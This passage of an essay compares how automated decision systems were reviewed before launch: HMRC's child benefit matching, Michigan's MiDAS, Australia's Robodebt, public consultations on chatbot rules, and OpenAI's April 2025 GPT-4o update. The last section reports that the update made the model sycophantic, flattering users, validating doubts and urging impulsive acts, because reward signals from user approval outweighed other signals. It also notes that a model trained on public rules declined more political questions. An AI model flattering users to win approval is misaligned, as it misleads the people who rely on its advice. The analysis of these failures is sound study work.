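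HMRC could still have mentioned the changes. The minutes for 19 June 2025, weeks after the workshop, list the child benefit proposal as waiting for revised paperwork from HMRC before it could go to the minister. The board later told the auditors that it would expect to hear about major changes between a pilot and a rollout, but that such changes were uncommon.

The documents from that summer describe the data exchange in detail but HMRC's use of the data only briefly. HMRC's agreement with the Home Office, *Memorandum of Understanding* (2026), lists the data fields, the security arrangements and the steps for exchanging records. In the last step, HMRC uses the data "to initiate enquiries, to substantiate the identified risk". *HMRC ‘Customer Abroad’* (2025), an entry in the public Digital Economy Act register, includes the note "Previous pilot (ID reference 341) now continued as Business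 as Usual". A reader would naturally assume that HMRC was continuing what it had tested. Outsiders could not easily find out otherwise, because HMRC had not published the business case. When a member of the House of Lords asked why, the Treasury minister Livermore replied that the register entry met the transparency requirement (*Debts and Fraud*, 2025).

The project kept the name and purpose under which it was approved. The risk to families depended on how it was configured, including how far back the travel data went, which checks came before the suspension, who carried them out and what the letter asked for. HMRC used the pilot's results of 61% and £15 million to justify a rollout that was configured differently.

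Reviewers could approve a specific configuration and require a new review only when a change affects whose payments stop or what people must do to get them back. The payroll check and the longer letter would both have qualified. Reviewing every change would be slow, and HMRC and the Home Office had already needed about two years to settle the legal basis for sharing the data. It would also defeat part of the purpose of a pilot, which is to find out what needs to change. HMRC lengthened the letter, for example, because of something it had learned in the pilot.

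This rule would not have caught the five years of travel data, because HMRC cannot report a change it doesn't know about. The board now makes organisations declare any variations once a year, which has the same weakness. To find this change, someone at HMRC would have had to examine the matches. Counting departures by year would have been enough, but HMRC looked at the overall match rate, which had hardly changed.

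## How Michigan and Australia automated fraud findings and debts without a human check

After HMRC moved its payroll check to the end of the process, a caseworker still looked at a family's records before ending a claim. Michigan's unemployment agency and Australia's welfare department skipped this step in most cases. Their systems compared two sets of records. If the records disagreed and the claimant didn't give a satisfactory explanation in time, the system recorded a fraud or a debt and the government began to collect the money.

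### What Michigan reviewed before launch

The 2008 financial crisis left Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency owing the federal government $3.8 billion. Carr adds in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that the state's auditor thought the agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments. In March 2011 the governor signed a law that cut unemployment benefits from 26 weeks to 20 and funded software to detect fraud, according to Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*. The agency hired three companies to build the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which went live in October 2013. Charette reports in *Michigan’s MiDAS Unemployment System* that the agency also wanted to cut more than 400 jobs, about a third of its staff.

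State legislators approved money for the software, and the contractors knew how it worked. In their accounts, journalists and claimants' lawyers mention no public consultation, pilot or independent legal review. A lawyer could have found at least one problem without seeing the software in use, because MiDAS dropped the old system's requirement that a member of staff review an accusation of fraud. Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman, later told Michigan Public's *State review* that fully automated fraud findings violated federal law.

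### From a mismatch to a finding of fraud

The agency had not published the algorithm by 2020. Outsiders know about it mainly from lawsuits and lawyers who compared their clients' cases. According to Undark, the lawyers found that MiDAS had searched six years of records and applied at least two bad rules.

One rule spread a person's income evenly over a quarter of the year. Kevin Grifka earned $9,407.13 in 2015 before his employer laid him off in early February. The agency divided this by the 13 weeks in the quarter and concluded that he had earned $723.62 every week, including the weeks when he was out of work.

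The other rule assumed that the employer was right when a claimant and an employer gave different accounts. Carmelita Colvin's employer, a cleaning company, reported that she had quit, which would have made her ineligible for benefits. Colvin said the company had suspended her and never called her back. The employer finally testified in late 2019 and admitted relying on second-hand accounts from two other workers. An investigator could have learned this with a phone call in 2014.

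After MiDAS flagged someone, it sent a questionnaire to their online benefits account, which many people checked only while claiming benefits. The person had ten days to answer. The agency then sent a letter accusing them of fraud, and 30 days later it could begin taking money from their wages and tax refunds. The penalty was four times the disputed amount, on top of repayment, so someone accused of wrongly receiving $2,000 owed $10,000 plus interest.

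Charette reports that the number of people suspected of fraud rose fivefold after the launch, and that the agency's income from fraud cases rose from about $3 million to more than $69 million in little over a year. The agency took the increase as a sign of success, though it meant either that the old system had been missing most of the fraud in Michigan or that the new one was accusing innocent people.

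### Records that MiDAS could not read

Internal documents and judges' decisions obtained by the Detroit Free Press show that MiDAS also made findings without all the relevant records. The newspaper's 2017 article appears in Government Technology as *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. Some data from the old mainframe had apparently not transferred properly, and some no longer existed in usable form. Claimants also sent documents by post and fax, which staff scanned into a separate system that MiDAS could not read.

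Robert Kester, a landscaper, truthfully told the agency that he had quit his job in August 2013, and the agency denied him benefits for that reason. MiDAS later generated a fraud finding against him, apparently without using his report. The agency's representative conceded at the hearing that Kester had committed no fraud. On 29 April 2014 a judge threw out the finding and blamed a "glitch" in MiDAS.

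In May 2014 CSG Government Solutions, a consultant working for the state, reported that staff were struggling with cases converted from the old system because the source documents were often missing. In July another judge wrote that a fraud notice had resulted from MiDAS's "inability to read fact-finding information". The consultant's reports mostly praised the system, so officials could have read them without alarm. But by that summer the agency had a good description of the fault from people with no reason to exaggerate it, and it kept issuing automated findings until August 2015.

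Nobody has established how many false findings the missing records caused. Agency officials would neither confirm nor deny a problem with the data. The rules on income and employers would have produced false accusations even with perfect records. Testing MiDAS before launch on old cases that investigators had decided by hand, using the data as the system received them, could have exposed all of these faults.

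### Reconciling the error rates

The agency first reviewed about 22,000 automated findings and reported in December 2016 that 93% were wrong. Charette gives the results of a later, fuller review that separated automated cases from those with some staff involvement.

| Cases reviewed | Number | Share wrong | Wrong findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated, first review | about 22,000 | 93% | about 20,500 |
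| Automated, later review | 40,195 | 85% | about 34,200 |
| Some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | about 9,900 |

The 93% and 85% figures are compatible if the later review included the first 22,000 cases, as seems likely. In that case, the remaining 18,000 or so had an error rate of about 75%. The first batch may have been worse, or the agency may have judged the later cases differently. Carr reports about 40,000 wrongful accusations, apparently counting every automated case as wrong.

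The lower error rate for cases with human involvement suggests that staff caught some mistakes, but they may also have handled different kinds of cases. An error rate of 44% is still terrible. A person who has the same incomplete file the computer used, and no time to call the claimant, will often make the same mistake.

Some claimants wrongly found to have committed fraud may still have owed a small repayment, but not the penalty. Fraud requires intent, and Michele Gilman, a law professor quoted by Undark, says most overpayments result from mistakes on forms.

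### Australia's review stayed inside the government

Two Australian government departments disagreed about the scheme later known as Robodebt before it began. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, designed the scheme. The Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy and law. Much of what is known about their dispute comes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes.

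Human Services had long compared the income benefit recipients reported with what their employers reported to the tax office. Each year, staff reviewed about 20,000 of the files most likely to contain an overpayment. They contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. The new plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, and most of the work would be done online without staff.

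The department consulted no outside groups with an interest in welfare, according to the inquiry's overview, reproduced in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Macdonald (2023) writes in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* that Tenille Collins, an assistant director at Human Services, had reservations in 2014 about putting the plan forward without testing it with "policy, legal or external stakeholders".

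### How averaging creates a debt

Australian law bases benefits on what a person earns in each fortnight, so that people get help when they need it. But the tax office usually had only a total for a longer period, often the whole year. If a recipient didn't explain a discrepancy, or simply confirmed the total, Human Services divided the total evenly among the fortnights.

Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses the job and spends the other 13 fortnights on benefit with no income. Suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200 a fortnight. This person correctly reports earning nothing while on benefit and receives the full payment. Averaging then produces a debt as follows:

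1. A$26,000 ÷ 26 fortnights = A$1,000 a fortnight
2. (A$1,000 − A$200) × 0.5 = A$400 too much benefit each fortnight
3. A$400 × 13 fortnights on benefit = A$5,200

The person owes nothing, but the department demands A$5,200, and the scheme's usual 10% penalty adds another A$520. Employers didn't have to give the exact dates of a job. If this employer had, all the income would have fallen in the first 13 fortnights and there would have been no debt.

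Averaging can also make a debt too small. A casual worker who was on benefit all year and earned A$400 every second fortnight would average A$200 a fortnight, so the calculation would miss the A$100 reduction due in each fortnight with work. Recipients don't complain about errors like this because they benefit from them.

### The advice against averaging

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people referred by the earlier inquiry, reconstructs the argument from emails. On 7 November 2014 a policy adviser at Social Services described most of what later went wrong. He called the plan flawed because it ignored the fortnightly rule in the law, and wrote that the debts could be wrong, that officials could not defend them "in a tribunal or court", and that the plan might discourage people from appealing.

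The formal legal advice followed on 18 December and was much weaker. A lawyer said in one sentence that an averaged debt "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". Social Services told nobody at Human Services about the advice before Christmas. Its officials had also not voiced their doubts in early meetings. One later said that the proposal had made him want to swear, but Human Services probably thought that Social Services liked the idea.

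Human Services had some reason to think averaging was lawful. One of its policy officers had read the legislation in October and concluded that it allowed averaging, and staff had already used averaging in some cases when they couldn't get figures from an employer. A draft budget proposal from December stated that the legal risk had been assessed and that no new legislation was necessary, but the National Anti-Corruption Commission found no evidence that anyone had consulted the department's lawyers about it. In January 2015, staff asked those lawyers for advice about online notices and about acting on tax data when a recipient didn't reply. The lawyers answered these questions but didn't discuss whether averaging was lawful.

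The department had also run something close to a backtest, and a planning document from December 2014 recorded that debts were 13.06% higher with averaging. Staff could have asked how much of this increase was money that people didn't owe. The overall figure also understates the problem, because debts that were too low would have offset some of those that were too high.

On 20 January 2015 Social Services finally objected in writing. It told Human Services that the method did not comply with social security law and that it felt "particularly strongly" about this. Jason Ryman, a director at Human Services, drafted a reply the next day. He argued that recipients could first supply their fortnightly income, that the department would average only if they didn't, and that no legislation specified how to calculate a debt. He asked Collins and another colleague to check his points, writing, "Hand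 on heart time – any exposure?" Collins replied that she didn't think there was.

### What ministers and the Cabinet learned

A February 2015 brief to Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister, stated that the plan would need a change in the law. On 20 February he agreed that the two departments should jointly develop the plan and the necessary legislation. By 3 March a new draft for the Cabinet stated that no legislation was necessary and did not mention averaging.

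On 25 March a Cabinet committee approved the plan as part of a budget that included 51 proposals from Morrison's portfolio. The document it received said there would be "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated", according to extracts in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. Ministers who knew only what was in that document could not have spotted the problem, which officials had known about for months.

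This omission also kept outsiders from seeing the plan. To make averaging lawful, the government would have had to ask parliament to pass a bill changing the rules for benefits paid years earlier. The Royal Commission thought such a bill would certainly have met opposition in parliament and from the public. Welfare groups and opposition politicians would then have seen the method before anyone received a debt notice.

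The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that Morrison had taken no steps to make sure the departments prepared the legislation, but the National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that he and three of the other five people it investigated had not engaged in corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Social Services officials while the departments prepared the Cabinet proposal. It did not refer him for prosecution, because there was not enough admissible evidence to prove a crime.

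### A pilot whose results nobody acted on

Human Services ran pilots in 2015 in which staff did the work by hand but still relied on tax data if the recipient didn't respond. Only about 40% of recipients made contact, so the department could have expected to average the income of the other 60%. Extracts from the inquiry's report call the resulting debts "probably inaccurate".

The department never properly evaluated the pilot. It began a limited online release in July 2016 and a full one in September, when the number of notices jumped to 20,000 a week. It did not plan to test the screens with recipients until 2017. By 27 January 2017 it had issued averaged debts to 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system. The pilot's figure was lower, at 60%, but that should have been more than enough to stop the rollout.

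Managers judged the scheme by the number of reviews they completed and the money they expected to save. A recipient who never replied was a success by these measures, because the case ended quickly and usually produced a debt. Briefings to the minister during 2016 reported these results and left out the problems that staff had raised.

### Why appeals reveal so few errors

People in both Michigan and Australia could appeal a wrong decision, but to do so they had to receive the notice, understand it, and have the time and confidence to respond.

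An agency could get all 10,000 of its decisions wrong and still report that 94% of them stood. If 30% of the notices reach the right person, 3,000 people know about the decision. If 20% of them appeal, the agency receives 600 appeals, and the other 9,400 decisions stand even if it loses every appeal. If every notice arrived, there would be 2,000 appeals at the same appeal rate, and the other 8,000 errors would remain hidden.

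People who appeal are also more likely than those who don't to have kept their payslips, to have a stable address or to know a lawyer. The appeal rate therefore can't show how many decisions are wrong, even if the agency counts appeals honestly. Nor does an agency losing most appeals show that most of its decisions are wrong, because people with a strong case are more likely to appeal.

In both places, many notices never reached the people they were meant for. Michigan sent notices to online accounts that people had stopped checking, and by the time it sent letters, many of those people had moved. Undark reports that the state auditor found that about 90% of more than 260,000 phone calls in one month of 2014 went unanswered. Brian Russell, an electrician, learned he had been accused of fraud only when the state took $11,000 from his tax refund, and then found that he had missed the deadline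 to appeal.

Human Services wrote to former recipients at old addresses and through online accounts they might no longer use. It left the compliance team's telephone number off the first letters so that people would respond online. The debt notices didn't explain how the debt was calculated, so even people who received one would have struggled to see what was wrong with the calculation.

Enough people appealed in Michigan to overwhelm the system. The backlog of appeals of all kinds peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17 (2016), and judges sided with the agency in only 21% of cases that did not involve fraud. The agency couldn't have worked out its overall error rate from these figures, but it could have checked a random sample of 100 automated fraud findings by hand, and at the error rate it later admitted, about 85 would have been wrong.

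Appeals were much better at revealing the cause of the errors. Michigan's judges identified the missing records within seven months of the launch. In Australia, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal cancelled some debts because an average could not prove what someone had earned in a particular fortnight. The Social Services adviser had made the same point in 2014.

Human Services recalculated the debts in those cases and kept averaging everyone else's income. It could have appealed to a higher level of the tribunal but didn't, so there was no ruling from that level to guide other cases. The tribunal's first-level decisions weren't public, so other recipients and their lawyers couldn't learn from them. In 2014 the same adviser had warned that the government would be unable to let averaged debts "reach a tribunal", but the department was able to do so by treating each loss as a problem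 with one person's file.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the tribunal publish important first-level decisions on social security and that both departments alert senior officials to significant ones. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024) describes how the law creating a new tribunal is meant to help it prevent similar systemic failures. These changes make it harder to hide a ruling, but they don't help people who never receive a notice.

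### The watchdog that got the wrong documents

By January 2017, newspapers were carrying many reports of wrong debts, and Australia's Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, opened an inquiry. The inquiry could have achieved more than appeals because the Ombudsman could examine the whole scheme.

Social Services first gave him a new legal opinion saying that officials could use averaging as a last resort. When he asked for earlier advice, it handed over the 2014 opinion but claimed that Human Services had since changed the plan to let people correct the data, which had been part of the plan from the beginning. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman, though again the admissible evidence was too weak for a prosecution.

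In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported technical problems but concluded that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law. Ministers cited his report for the next two years. In August 2018 an outside law firm sent Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible. The department did not ask for a final version or act on the draft.

### Defences, court rulings and compensation

Ministers defended Robodebt as a way to recover taxpayers' money and said that recipients had every chance to correct the figures. Some recipients did owe money, and an agency can reasonably expect people to answer its letters. But the department asked for payslips from as long as five years earlier, when its own website had told people to keep them for six months. A person's failure to reply also doesn't show how much they earned in a particular fortnight.

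The government avoided a court ruling for as long as it could. When a recipient named Masterton challenged a debt in 2019, Human Services recalculated it to zero, hoping to end the case. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without other evidence that the person's income had been steady. That November the government settled another case, *Amato*, and the Federal Court declared that the averaged data could not prove the debt. The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged data the same month.

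The Australian government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled A$1.751 billion in debts, according to the Royal Commission. A first class action paid out about A$112 million in 2022, roughly the interest that people could have earned on the money they had repaid. The claimants' lawyers appealed that settlement in September 2024, and the Federal Court approved a new one on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The new settlement totals A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. The Department of Social Services' ministerial statement, *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*, said payments should begin before the end of 2026.

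Michigan's agency said in 2016 that it generally agreed with the state auditor's criticisms and had already begun making changes. It had stopped issuing automated findings, and trained staff now investigated every case. In a 2017 settlement of a federal lawsuit, it agreed not to issue automated findings again without human review. It later reported that it had reversed about two-thirds of the fraud findings from 2013 to 2015 and repaid $21 million.

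The agency fought a separate claim for damages, which a state appeals court dismissed in July 2017 because the claimants had sued too late. They appealed, and in January 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, an average of roughly $6,700 each before any legal fees. Colvin had cleared her name in early 2020, nearly six years after the agency accused her. By then she had earned a degree in criminal justice, and a sheriff's office had refused to hire her because of the fraud charge and her unpaid debt to the state.

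People had to register by 6 March 2026 to claim a share of the Australian settlement. The government sent notices by post, email, text message or online account, and about 125,000 people registered, The New Daily (2026) reports. A Senate committee's report, *Accountability and justice*, had estimated that about 433,000 people received unlawful debts. Fewer than a third of that number registered, though some of the 433,000 may not have been eligible.

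## What members of the public and expert testers are asked about a frontier model before release

Developers of frontier models have asked members of the public which rules a chatbot should follow and which of several answers they prefer, but seldom consult them about a particular model. The developers' own staff, sometimes with outside experts, judge whether a new model is ready for release.

### Rules written by a thousand Americans

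In 2023 Anthropic, the American company that develops the chatbot Claude, and a research group called the Collective Intelligence Project ran a public consultation. They asked participants to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). Anthropic already trained Claude with a method called Constitutional AI, in which developers write a list of principles, known as a constitution, and train the model to prefer answers that fit them. The experiment replaced the company's list with one from the public.

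*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a public consultation with 1,002 people who roughly matched the US adult population in age, gender, income and region. Participants voted on short statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things" and could add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and rules the model could not follow, such as "The AI should report illegal activity", which left 275 statements.

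Software then sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. A statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other, and it needed about 0.72 to enter the constitution. If one group is twice as large as the other, a statement that everyone in the larger group and half of the smaller one agree with has 83% support overall but scores 0.5 and fails. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process a kind of rule by the majority. The scoring made it harder for the larger group to outvote the smaller one but did not protect a minority that the software had not identified as a group.

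About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public emphasized objectivity and adapting to people with disabilities more. Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, and the models did equally well on tests of language and maths. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. Anthropic's *Model Card Claude 3* reports one lasting change from this research, a principle on respect for disability rights.

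Few participants could have predicted that the model trained on the public's rules would match Americans' opinions slightly less well than the other model did, at every point from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this happened because it declined more often to give political opinions, probably as a result of the rules on impartiality. Some people who voted for an unbiased chatbot may not have wanted one that refuses to answer.

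Nobody asked the participants which rule should take priority when two conflict, so the researchers left that to the model. They also had no direct measure of whether the model followed its constitution. According to *C3AI* (2025), researchers had yet to investigate this for any particular principle.

### Rankings instead of rules

OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, sets out how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, published in February 2025, reported on pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. A more detailed exercise followed in August.

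OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Participants did not have to read the Model Spec. Each reviewed 5 to 20 invented requests to a chatbot on subjects where people's values differ, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had its model GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. The participants' rankings agreed with the model's about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

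The 80% agreement is weaker support for the rules than it seems. OpenAI acknowledges that it had trained the ranking model on human preference data, which probably influenced how the model read the rules. The model may therefore have ranked some answers highly because people tend to like them, and a strict reader of the Model Spec might have agreed with the participants less often.

OpenAI adopted some of the proposals from the exercise. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) lists among them a clarification that models may write political content for a broad audience regardless of the politician or party. Many participants also wanted political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI refused because of the danger of mass targeting. A large share supported erotica for consenting adults, but OpenAI postponed this until it had better safeguards.

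The refusal on political content was reasonable because participants judged only one answer at a time. A persuasive letter to one voter looks harmless, and nobody in the study saw the ten million different letters that would create the danger. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether its final proposals matched what they had meant.

In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) used the same study to examine people's reasons. Participants had also written and rated criteria for a good answer, and about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests remained after cleaning. Many of these criteria conflict. For example, in one request, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. Participants wanted the chatbot to state a clear moral objection, but also to keep a neutral tone and not scold.

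Hitzig and colleagues then tested whether scores based on the criteria predicted how 982 people would rank new answers. The higher-scoring answer won slightly more than 60% of individual comparisons, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The scores matched the crowd's average order about 75% of the time. A developer could use them to estimate a crowd's average preferences, but they are a poor guide to what one user will like.

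Anthropic's more recent efforts have been less like a vote. *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes the company's talks in 2026 with scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Anthropic hopes the talks may inform Claude's constitution and the behaviours it tests. One conversation, about how a mentor can act as an outside conscience, led researchers to give Claude a tool that returned a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude's rate of misaligned behaviour fell markedly on several internal tests, but the researchers don't yet know how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from pausing. In a separate study listed on Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page, nearly 81,000 people described how they use AI and what they hope for and fear from it, but they were already Claude users.

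### What such exercises can settle

These exercises mostly collect preferences about rules, as Ofqual's consultation did. That is appropriate for some questions, such as whether a chatbot should take a side on universal basic income by default, which depends more on values than on engineering. But a thousand people are a small sample of a worldwide user base, and the company keeps the final say. OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt public proposals that would change rules ranked higher in the Model Spec's order of priority.

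OpenAI's participants had an advantage over Ofqual's respondents because they saw actual answers rather than just a description of a method. But the answers came from invented conversations, and nobody could judge from them how a chatbot would affect a lonely person who talked to it every night for a month. A preference for honest answers also can't show how often a new model will give dishonest ones.

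Governments have begun to examine the models themselves. In June 2026, a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result licensing in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks.

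The public has no part in this arrangement. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that officials would not disclose how the arrangement works. Detailed results about hacking or weapons could help attackers, so some secrecy is justified, but that reason hardly applies to the basic procedure. Members of the public can therefore comment on the rules for a model, but they have not seen it, and the officials who can see it need not disclose how they judge it.

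### The update that flattered people

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more prone to flatter users or agree with them to please them. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, a rule few people would dispute. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

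OpenAI makes such updates by training a model further. It shows the model examples of ideal answers, then scores answers the model writes itself. The training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score combines several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, safe and in line with the Model Spec.

For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also made changes involving fresher training data and memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

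Harmless changes can add up. Suppose an answer gets up to ten points from the main signal and up to ten more for user approval.

| | Main signal | User approval | Total with 20% weight on approval | Total with 40% weight on approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank answer | 8 | 5 | 7.4 | 6.8 |
| Flattering answer | 6 | 9 | 6.6 | 7.2 |

If approval has no weight, the frank answer scores 8 and the flattering one scores 6. The frank answer still scores higher after a change that gives approval a weight of 20%. Two such changes raise the weight to 40%, and training then favours flattery, though a test of either change alone would have found nothing wrong.

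### Four kinds of check

OpenAI put the combined update through several checks before launch.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Did not stop the launch |
| Hands-on expert testing | How the model feels in conversation | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |
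| A/B test | Thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small share of users | Users seemed to like it |

The expert testers were experienced model designers who knew the Model Spec well. OpenAI calls their work "vibe checks" and relies on it to find problems that don't show up in the numbers. Some testers worried about the change in the model's tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

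OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because of a few people's impressions. It launched the update and later said this was "the wrong call". Willison (2025), in a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and the A/B test over the testers.

Lambert (2025), a researcher who works on this kind of training, estimates in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that a review like this produces hundreds of measurements. He writes that models often feel odd in ways that are hard to identify, and that AI researchers learn to trust what they can measure. If testers feel uneasy about many updates that turn out well, their unease about one more is weak evidence of a problem, which makes the laboratory's decision easier to understand.

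OpenAI's testers told the right people that something was wrong but not what it was, so the company did not quite overrule someone who had foreseen the failure. Jon Coles, by contrast, had told Ofqual how its model would go wrong and which calculation would prove it. Others at OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and research teams were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work had not become part of the checks before launch.

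Besides launching or cancelling the update, OpenAI could have delayed it for a week to find out what the testers were noticing. Users lose very little when an improvement to a chatbot's personality arrives late, so even a vague doubt could have justified a short delay.

### Why approval could not reveal the fault

People press thumbs up or down right after reading an answer. Someone who shows ChatGPT a bad business plan and is told it is brilliant feels good at that moment. When the business fails months later, they may never connect the failure with the chatbot. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the update, OpenAI admits that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

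The users who rated the answers were the ones being flattered. Lambert quotes John Schulman, another AI researcher, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes a request and rates the answer. A stranger reading the conversation could more easily see that a user's business plan was bad.

The A/B test was also weak because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then used the same kind of feedback to judge it. A model would do well on this test whether it had learned to be more helpful or to flatter.

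Testing on more users would not have helped. If 55% of people prefer the flattering version, a test on 1,000 people will show about 55%, give or take 3 points. A test on a million people will narrow the margin to a tenth of a point, but both results favour launching. A longer test might have done better, since people can tire of constant praise, but some of the harm would never appear in ratings or usage.

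A simple, direct test for sycophancy is to submit the same essay twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and compare the grades. Researchers had been publishing on sycophancy for years, and Lambert lists several of their papers, but OpenAI had no test in its launch process that tracked it.

Part of the reason is that the tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, such as someone seeking help with a cyberattack, rather than people who ask for advice in good faith and get too much agreement. OpenAI also said that it had not fully recognised how many people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier. Its tests therefore reflected an older pattern of use.

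In mid-April, shortly before the rollout began, OpenAI said it would stop assessing models before release for the risk that they could persuade or manipulate people, and would rely instead on its terms of use and on monitoring after release, Fortune (2025) reported. Those assessments covered matters such as elections and propaganda, so they would probably not have caught a chatbot that praised bad business plans.

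An error in training and testing seems more likely than a deliberate choice to explain why OpenAI's update made ChatGPT more flattering. Lambert, who had spoken to people who train model behaviour at several laboratories, said that user retention was not remotely on their minds, and OpenAI's own public rules discouraged what the model was doing. Yet Lambert writes that a surprising number of respected people in AI thought OpenAI had made the change on purpose and withdrawn it only because of the reaction. Companies do gain from keeping users engaged, and even an innocent error can persist for longer when it also raises approval.

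### Three and a half days

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. It expected people to notice little difference, so it made no announcement. Over the weekend it monitored usage and feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

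The users in the A/B test had seemed to like the same model. Complaints after launch may have revealed the fault better because people could describe it and show each other examples. A thumbs-down shows that someone disliked an answer but not why, and when most ratings are positive, the negative ones are hard to see in the average.

### What OpenAI changed, and whether it worked

OpenAI promised to treat deception, personality problems and other behavioural problems as reasons to block a launch, even if its only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B results looked good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before everyone else. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

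The evidence that this worked is indirect. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) tested how well OpenAI's models followed the Model Spec on 596 short prompts.

| Model | Answers that complied |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The newer models clearly did better, but the totals cover every kind of rule, so a model could improve on most of them while becoming more sycophantic. The prompts test 225 separate points, with fewer than three prompts for each on average. They are simple, everyday requests, but flattery may do most of its harm over long conversations. GPT-5 Thinking graded all the answers and got the highest score, perhaps because it gave higher grades to answers like its own.

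Guo and Wolfe caution that part of the improvement was to be expected, because the Model Spec had changed since OpenAI trained the older models. OpenAI has since revised the Spec again, so the March scores measure compliance with an earlier version. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces the new version, dated 29 October 2026, which reorganises the guidance around five values.

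The clearest evidence that OpenAI now listens to uneasy testers would be an update it held back because of their concerns, despite good quantitative results. A compliance score cannot show this. Outsiders may find it easier to check in future, since OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to let four outside organisations assess its models and safeguards from inside the company, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

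In OpenAI's 2025 study, members of the public ranked answers to requests supposedly written by someone else, so nobody was judging praise of their own ideas. OpenAI used those rankings to revise its rules. A similar panel could also compare a new model's answers with the old model's before each launch. The panel would be more likely to notice flattery than the users receiving it.

### Withdrawing an update and restoring a benefit

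This failure was shorter than the government ones. OpenAI kept the previous model and could switch everyone back to it in a day. Ofqual could not give a student back a university place that had gone to someone else, and HMRC told one father that restoring his child benefit could take up to ten weeks. It is reasonable to accept more uncertainty before launch when a mistake is much easier to reverse.

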